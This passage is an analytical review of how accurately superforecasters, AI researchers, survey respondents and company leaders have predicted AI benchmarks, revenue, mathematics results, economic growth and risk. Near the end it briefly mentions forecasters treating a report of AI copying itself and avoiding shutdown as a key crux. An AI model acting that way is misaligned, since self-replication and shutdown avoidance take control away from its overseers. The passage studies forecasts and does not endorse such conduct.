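Forecasters had reason to expect less than the trend suggested, because trends do break. One XPT team noted that if spending on AI training kept growing at its earlier rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budgets of the biggest companies. The superforecasters' forecast of training costs was too low, but extrapolating that trend would have overshot Epoch's $60 million estimate for 2023 by a factor of more than 3,000.

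The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups' climate forecasts in the XPT were too optimistic. So the participants weren't cautious about every technology, and a general rule to expect faster progress would have made their climate forecasts even worse.

Cautious forecasts about the wider economy have also done well so far. One LEAP expert wrote that big changes to major systems take longer than four or five years, and that even very good AI would run into unexpected barriers when people tried to use it. This is a strong argument for caution about jobs and economic growth, because companies have to reorganise their work and customers have to accept the results. The argument is weak for benchmarks, because researchers can test a new model as soon as they have access to it, without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

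Time horizons are a harder case because they are meant to reflect real work. METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require people to work together, so it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean in practice. METR also thinks there is a good argument that growth in time horizons will eventually speed up, but says there is little data on how much. A forecaster who is unsure about the trend should therefore allow for faster as well as slower growth.

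The LEAP experts didn't allow for enough progress on FrontierMath. Their ranges for the end of 2025 were reasonable, with a median 75th percentile of 41%, just above the actual 40%. Their median 75th percentile was 70% for the end of 2027 and 93% for the end of 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

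## What have AI practitioners predicted, and how accurate were they?

People who follow or work with AI forecast most 2025 benchmark scores well, but they expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. Published AI researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, predicting that AI systems would take until the 2050s to achieve a result they seem to have achieved in 2026. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, usually predicted dates that were somewhat too early.

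No one has surveyed a random sample of AI practitioners. These forecasts come from newsletter readers, researchers who published conference papers, a small team that studies AI timelines and a few company leaders. Some of these people are only loosely practitioners.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 respondents remained after the organisers filtered the data. Respondents could skip any question.

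Most of the sample came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Only about 60 people, or 15% of the sample, had more than five years. Having some experience is also a much looser standard than building AI systems every day.

Half of the respondents thought high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2030. Some were very good forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. So the survey is better evidence about people who follow AI closely and like forecasting than about the typical engineer.

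| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
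| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Every benchmark forecast except the one for SWE-bench Verified was at least slightly too low. But the respondents clearly expected rapid progress, and on the whole they were right.

The typical respondent was less accurate on FrontierMath than the 40% figure, though. That figure combines low forecasts from before OpenAI announced o3 with much higher ones from afterwards, so its accuracy is partly luck.

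RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code provided, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Respondents therefore expected AI to go from well below that baseline to slightly above it within a year. Halfway through the year, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had outperformed the median human expert across five tasks when given 32 hours in total. The final 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also on only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested some of its strongest rivals, so the true best score may have been higher, which would make the forecast too low. A few respondents guessed too high, predicting scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven tasks.

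### A forecast that the benchmark couldn't meet

Respondents who gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had good reasons. AI companies worked hard on this benchmark because they advertised their scores on it. Reasoning models seemed well suited to it, and o3 had already reached about 72%. Many of these respondents expected the score to keep rising to around 90%, where the benchmark would be nearly saturated.

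Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that this didn't happen. It doubted that faulty problems were to blame, because earlier analyses suggested that only 5–10% of them had errors. But OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%.

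The forecast of 88% was therefore probably higher than a model could score without having seen the problems beforehand. All the models that Epoch AI had run solved 87% between them, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. The respondents may have correctly predicted how good AI would be at programming but overestimated the score that was possible on this test. It would be a mistake for them to lower their expectations of coding agents because of this result.

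### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The largest miss was on revenue. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast, even though these respondents were unusually optimistic about AI.

The forecasts were too low partly because this question also gave respondents an old starting value. The $4.7 billion they saw used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion a year between them. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio, and the rest comes from revenue growing 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue only to double or triple.

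Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be lower for a company growing this fast. Their explanations show little sign of this. Of the 33 people who gave one, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. The other 22 didn't make clear which they meant.

Survey respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise in the rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without human control) and 30% for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for someone who said 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that models would soon give non-experts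 much help in making such weapons.

Three questions are too few to judge a group by, and OpenAI assigns its own ratings. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the end of the year, so nobody could score the persuasion forecasts.

Respondents expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. Some predicted that job losses and fears about safety would make AI a major public issue within the year. They may have assumed that other people were paying as much attention to AI as they were.

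### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This large disagreement about the future made little difference to accuracy. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away if they don't think benchmarks measure the abilities that matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. They disagree about when advanced AI will arrive partly because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean, so one year of scores can't settle the question.

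AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. It will be a harder test in one respect, because o3's arrival helped many of the 2025 respondents see that progress had sped up.

### AI Impacts' survey of published researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish AI research. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not release them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives a fuller account of the method. The organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

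Everyone in this sample had published AI research, so they fit the usual idea of an AI expert much better than AI Digest's respondents do. The response rate was low, so people with strong views about the future of AI may be overrepresented. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at these venues. Those researchers are the most likely to know what unreleased models can do.

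The best-known question in the survey is when there will be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date has moved earlier every time. A group that makes full use of what it knows shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its next revision, so this pattern suggests that researchers have been slow to adjust. It isn't proof, because different people answered each time. The 2023 survey also covered six venues, up from two in 2022, which could explain some of the 12-year shift between the two surveys.

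The researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Their median year for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. When the survey asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later. These answers seem hard to reconcile, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and phrasing may contribute. It would be a mistake to treat 2042 as a precise forecast.

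AI Digest's respondents answered a question with almost the same definition in the same weeks. Their median was 2030, 12 years earlier than that of AI Impacts' researchers, though both groups could be called "AI experts". The groups also differed on risk. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, while 51% of AI Impacts' researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The two risk questions are not identical, and no outcome so far can show which group is closer.

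### What the researchers expected in mathematics

One of the survey's forecasts already looks very wrong. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem.

AI systems have since produced many such results. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September and the Riemann proof in November.

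OpenAI also announced in October that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that only 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly 9%, and it has not released data on which ones they failed to solve. These results don't show that AI can solve whatever problem a mathematician chooses. But the survey forecast was about when AI would solve at least one such problem, so a single correct proof is enough to make its date of 2054 about 28 years too late.

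This is a better test of what people thought AI could do than LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, where a forecaster could give a low probability because of the prize committee's two-year rule. The median of 2054 means that researchers with technical knowledge typically expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two, though each of them might have allowed some chance of an early solution.

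Researchers' views about the order of events may be more useful than the dates they predict. The participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a similar order. They expected AI to speed up programming, then handle parts of research projects while people set the direction, and eventually run whole research cycles alone. They disagreed widely about when this would lead to very rapid improvement in AI and how rapid it would be. The interviews didn't produce forecasts that can be scored for accuracy.

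### How AI 2027 has held up

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario published in early 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In the scenario, coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better coding agents, until AI surpasses people at a wide range of tasks in 2027. Its writers study AI progress for a living but don't build the leading models, so they are closer to skilled forecasters than to practitioners.

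The group grades the scenario by its pace. If something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality, AI is moving at 75% of the scenario's speed on that measure. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group first graded the scenario in February 2026 and put the overall pace at about two-thirds of the scenario's. By the middle of the year the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%, which Todd considers good enough to make AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

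The two gradings aren't directly comparable because, for the later one, the group dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The result also depends on which measures the group included and how it averaged them. The group left out the computing power of China's largest AI company because there was too little data.

The scenario's most important milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimates that this would happen in mid-2027 if progress held steady at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it held at 60%.

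The scenario underestimated revenue, as the AI Digest forecasts did. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Its worst error was overestimating public attention to AI, which AI Digest's respondents also did. The group was satisfied with the part about automated coding in early 2026, but much less so with the next part, in which China's government combines its AI projects and prioritizes computing power. So people who follow AI closely can be quite good at forecasting the technology but much worse at forecasting how governments and the public will react to it.

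AI 2027 describes what its writers considered the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so slower progress than in the scenario doesn't necessarily mean that they were too optimistic. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI coder was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028. He had added time for limitations and mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

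The group has also revised its forecasts in both directions. Observer describes a move to later dates, with human-level AI likely between 2029 and 2032. By April 2026, the forecasters had made their dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Revising forecasts in response to evidence is a good sign, but it also means that a quotation from the group can be out of date within a few months.

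### Dario Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. His forecast became the standard example of an exaggerated prediction by an AI company.

The deadline for 90% was September 2025. In January 2026, according to Observer, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a lower figure: Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. The figures may differ because Cherny and Anthropic counted different things. If Cherny is right, Anthropic reached 90% no more than about four months late, but by the company's later figure, it may still have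 been short of 90% eight months after the deadline.

Either way, Amodei was much closer than someone who expected little change. Anthropic says that Claude's share of the company's code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so it grew to a majority in little more than a year.

But Amodei spoke about code in general, and Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers, because its staff have early access to its models and strong reasons to use them. The figures don't show that AI was writing 90% of the code at banks or hospitals, so Anthropic's reports can't confirm a forecast about all the world's code. If he meant only companies like Anthropic, his claim was less dramatic than most people thought. He gave no resolution criteria, so his critics and defenders can both claim to be right.

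Writing code is also only part of software engineering. People can still decide what to build, divide the work into tasks and check the results even when AI writes nearly every line. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a stronger forecast, that AI was six to 12 months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, and a high share of AI-written code won't be enough to show that the forecast was right.

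### Were company leaders too optimistic?

Todd thinks company leaders are only a little too optimistic. Amodei's forecast about code fits Todd's six-to-18-month rule reasonably well if the forecast applies only to Anthropic. Demis Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems was also slightly early.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did better still. Todd names him as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

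These cases are not a fair sample of what technology executives have promised, because people remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars would look much worse under Todd's rule.

Amodei's commercial incentive is especially clear, because Anthropic sells a coding agent and he was partly forecasting his own product's success. But leaders also know how much their companies plan to spend, and they can help a forecast come true, for example by getting their own engineers to use the product.

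Anthropic made the forecast about code and also supplied the figures that people use to judge it. The mathematics forecasts are easier to check independently, because outside mathematicians can examine a proof.

Some leaders' forecasts will be much harder to judge. The business site Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028 from 50% to 65%, after that month's results in mathematics and physics. Unlike Amodei, Legg gave a probability, which makes clear how confident he is. But people disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, and they may well still disagree after 2028.

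## Where do the two groups differ on the same question?

Superforecasters and experts now give similar dates for advances in what AI systems can do. They sometimes differ about how quickly people will use those abilities, though neither group consistently predicts slower adoption. By far their largest disagreement is about whether very capable AI would cause extreme changes to society. Comparing the groups' forecasts is safe only when they answered the same question, because a change of wording can move a group's forecast by decades, as the survey of published AI researchers showed.

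### Dates for AI abilities

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030 and the public in 2037. All three dates may be too late. METR reported a horizon of about three hours in May 2026, and even if that doubles only every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

The same survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

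Both groups gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived. Assuming it does, the median forecast for the year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Someone with the median expert's answers therefore gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%), and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The three-year gap between the groups is much smaller than the experts' own uncertainty. On the same assumption, their median forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

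Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts since 2025. The gap between the two groups' average ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 roughly halved in nine months. This comparison includes only people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the smaller gap. In 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By 2026, they most often expected it to be a "technology of the century", like electricity. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" also rose, from 38% to 53%.

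Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the group averages don't show. Among participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

### Computer scientists and industry professionals

LEAP's "experts" include economists and policy researchers, but the first three surveys show little sign that their caution hides much faster forecasts from the people closest to the technology. FRI compared every pair of expert categories on the same 68 forecasts it used to compare experts with the public. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

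FRI says the 32 significant differences between the groups are similar to what chance would produce. At the 5% threshold it used, chance would produce about 20, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But many of the forecasts are answers to the same question for different dates, so a single real difference could show up several times.

On the question about Millennium Prize Problems, the 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals who answered the survey gave forecasts similar to those of the 60 economists and 97 policy researchers, according to LEAP. The forecasts were similar even though computer scientists might be expected to know more than economists about AI's mathematical abilities.

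These results don't rule out moderate differences, which are hard to detect in groups of about 60 people. They are also weak evidence of what people at the leading AI companies expect, because only 20 of the 76 industry professionals on the panel worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected much faster progress than the other 56, the median for the whole category might hardly reflect it.

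Forecasts differ far more within each group than between the two groups, so knowing that someone is a computer scientist or a superforecaster doesn't help much in predicting their forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the Millennium Prize question, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30% or less.

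### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's figure of 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 is a poor guide to what panelists believe about AI, because it is a predicted share of votes. A blogger who worked through the problem with FRI distinguished three questions that sound alike:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that more panelists will choose "rapid" than any other description?
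- What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked the last of these questions, but it described the second in a footnote and reported the answers in its main text as if it had asked the first.

A panelist's answer can be far from the probability she gives to an outcome. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, by mistake or because they read the description differently. The average share she should expect is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%. FRI scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is that average.

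FRI's corrected wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show what panelists meant. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too, since the descriptions of the three scenarios were more than three pages long.

FRI sensibly asked about the panel's vote, because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid and a vote gives researchers a definite answer to score. But it would have been better to ask for each respondent's own probability of rapid progress as well, even though nobody could score it objectively.

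*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, asked 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals and 38 superforecasters for the probability that a panel would judge slow, moderate or rapid progress the best description of 2030. Economists gave the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, an average of 14.0%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. Both figures are well below LEAP's 23%. LEAP asked for predicted vote shares, which may overstate people's belief in rapid progress, but the samples also differed.

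Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a 45.0% probability, and economists gave it 38.6%. Even in this scenario, AI systems can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Forecasters who expect less progress still have to choose "slow", so a high probability for it could mean they expect anything from steady improvement to almost none.

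### Would AI speed up AI research?

In 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot study on whether AI could greatly speed up AI progress. They surveyed 10 superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

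METR defined progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in the methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The threefold acceleration means that the same multiplication of effective compute happens in a third of the time. If effective compute had grown tenfold every year from 2018, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. With a threefold acceleration, it would then grow a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold each year.

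| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap nearly disappears if AI can do the month-long projects, and METR concludes that finding out whether it can would resolve most of the disagreement. On that condition, the superforecasters' median chance of acceleration rises from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rises only from 20% to 20.5%. A superforecaster who gave both median answers can't have thought AI had more than about a 44% chance of beating humans at these projects, because a 44% chance of success followed by an 18% chance of acceleration already gives 8%. An expert who gave both median answers must have thought either that AI was almost certain to succeed or that its success would make little difference to the chance of acceleration.

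That reasoning applies to individuals, but the medians may come from different people. With only 10 superforecasters, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so one person changing their mind can shift it noticeably. METR also warns that some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude and that others may have understood acceleration differently. The eight experts weren't typical AI researchers. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field and three others had done machine-learning research, but all eight had experience forecasting AI. The near-convergence is a reason to run a larger study, but the evidence is too weak to establish it as a fact about superforecasters.

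If AI did better than humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, neither group would have changed its forecast much. Many participants already expected this by 2027, and some pointed out that the benchmark leaves out the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires. The groups disagreed more about a third test, whether a panel of experts would agree that AI could replace human researchers. If the panel did agree, the pilot's experts thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical, so part of the disagreement was about whether replacing researchers would be enough to speed up progress that much.

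### Three dates for a superhuman coder

The forecasts behind AI 2027 show more precisely where people can disagree about capability. For *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from FutureSearch to predict when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. That meant the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent would do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

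Eli Lifland's median was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from 2026 to 2040, Lifland's from 2026 to beyond 2050 and FutureSearch's from 2027 to beyond 2050, so all three include 2027 to 2040. FutureSearch's team are not necessarily certified superforecasters, and Lifland is a skilled forecaster himself, so this comparison is not a test of superforecasters against practitioners.

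All of them started from the point when AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench, then estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to overcome each remaining obstacle.

| What AI still has to learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests and detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
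| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master the specific work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Reach the required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Overcome anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long projects sooner than the other two did, but its overall date is later because of obstacles that benchmarks measure badly. The largest difference is over work without ready-made tests. Programmers can train a system on tasks that software marks automatically, but Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch argues that if a task takes people six months, producing the training data or checking the results could take about as long.

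Lifland and Jurkovic thought AI's ability to work on large codebases would grow steadily, much as time horizons have. Schwarz thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of problem and might need new training methods. He also expected the price of running models to fall about tenfold a year, while the other two relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. He thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was getting a team of agents to divide up work and communicate.

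Jurkovic's forecast was earlier than Lifland's partly because he thought a superhuman coder would need a shorter time horizon. In a simpler model that extends METR's trend, he put the requirement at about six weeks, while Lifland put it at 10 years. Counting only working hours, reaching those horizons from the early 2025 level of 15 minutes at 80% reliability takes about 10 doublings for Jurkovic and 16 for Lifland. Both assumed an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, so Lifland's six extra doublings would take more than two years if that pace stayed constant.

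Yet the simpler model originally gave both of them a median of 2027. Both gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Then 10 doublings take about 29 months and 16 take about 37, so even a large disagreement about the required horizon shifts the date by only eight months. This assumption is very strong, because it implies that even infinitely many doublings would take less than four years.

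Lifland revised the model in May 2025, which moved his result from 2027 to 2029. In December, he and Jurkovic also disclosed an error in the code for the method based on RE-Bench. The error exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which made the method's date about nine months too early.

Their shared assumption about time horizons has held up well so far. Growth from 15 minutes in early 2025 to about three hours in spring 2026 implies a doubling roughly every four months. But FutureSearch didn't dispute fast benchmark progress, so this doesn't show whose date is better. Evidence about how well agents work with vague instructions in a company's own codebase would be more useful.

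### Deployment

Superforecasters forecast much slower growth in driverless taxis than experts did. But on most LEAP questions about the use of AI, the two groups' forecasts are close, and on one, superforecasters expect far more use than experts do.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centres worldwide, end of 2030 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
| Share of US electricity used for AI, 2040 | 10% | 12% |
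| When three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | 2033 | 2032 |
| Share of new hires at top technology companies with up to a year's experience, 2040 | 10% | 7.8% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 45% | 25% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on data centres. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher forecast for junior hiring, which could mean that they expect AI to replace fewer beginners. But some panelists attributed low hiring to the economy, so the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

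The drug forecasts were similar for 2027 and 2030 and differed only for 2040. Panelists with low forecasts noted that US approval typically takes more than 10 years, and those with high forecasts expected AI to be a standard tool in drug discovery by 2040. Both views can be right, because a long approval process delays AI's effect on sales but does not limit its eventual size. Superforecasters may expect a slow start and a large effect later, as Mayland did for driverless cars.

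Definitions may also explain part of the difference. If any use of machine learning makes a drug "AI-discovered", nearly all new drugs may qualify by 2040. Panelists disagreed about this, and the medians don't show which definition each group had in mind.

### Economic growth after rapid progress

Forecasters disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. Karger and colleagues separated these disagreements by asking for growth forecasts under each of their scenarios. They grouped the industry and policy professionals together as "AI experts".

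| Annual US growth | Superforecasters | AI experts | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.5% |

The superforecasters and AI experts agree completely about economic growth this decade. For the late 2040s, their median forecasts under rapid AI progress differ by 1.3 percentage points. That is a large gap for a growth rate, because an economy growing at 5.3% a year doubles in about 13 years, while one growing at 4.0% takes about 18.

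Even so, the groups' ranges overlap heavily. Superforecasters' median 10th and 90th percentiles for that period were 1.0% and 7.0%, and the AI experts' were 2.3% and 9.3%. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with those within them. They also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

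The researchers fixed only the level of AI in 2030, so two people who accept the rapid scenario could still have very different AI systems in mind for 2049. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics in the later forecasts could therefore be disagreement about technical progress after 2030.

### Extreme effects on society

The METR pilot found a much larger gap on extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each of the four events, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, a difference of at least 36 times.

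The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold or tenfold. They raised their forecasts by similar proportions, but doubling a 0.4% probability adds only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 20 points for a 20% probability.

In their explanations, the experts generally said that a threefold acceleration implied AGI. Superforecasters were split on that, and also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected physical and technical limits and human intervention. So some of the gap may come from different ideas of how capable the AI would be, even when the question was supposed to hold capability fixed.

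Superforecasters think serious harm from AI is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

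More superforecasters (69.8%) than experts (57.5%) expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone can hold that view and still expect serious accidents. The two groups in LEAP seem to agree that AI will probably do serious damage at some point, so the large gap in the pilot may be specific to unprecedented events. It may also reflect who the eight experts were.

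### Which events would change people's minds?

FRI studied the disagreement about extreme outcomes in more depth in a 22-person project on AI risk in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. FRI chose both groups for their opposing views, so the gap between them doesn't show how far superforecasters and AI experts disagree in general.

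The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even these shifts may not have resulted from debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

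The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would become less worried if several more years passed without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer would reduce the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points on average.

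FRI gives an example of how a fairly informative event could affect each side. A concerned person whose risk estimate starts at 25% might give a reassuring event a 20% chance. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% might give an alarming event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. In both cases the probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates equals the starting one, as it should. The sceptic's estimate can more than triple and still be far below the concerned person's.

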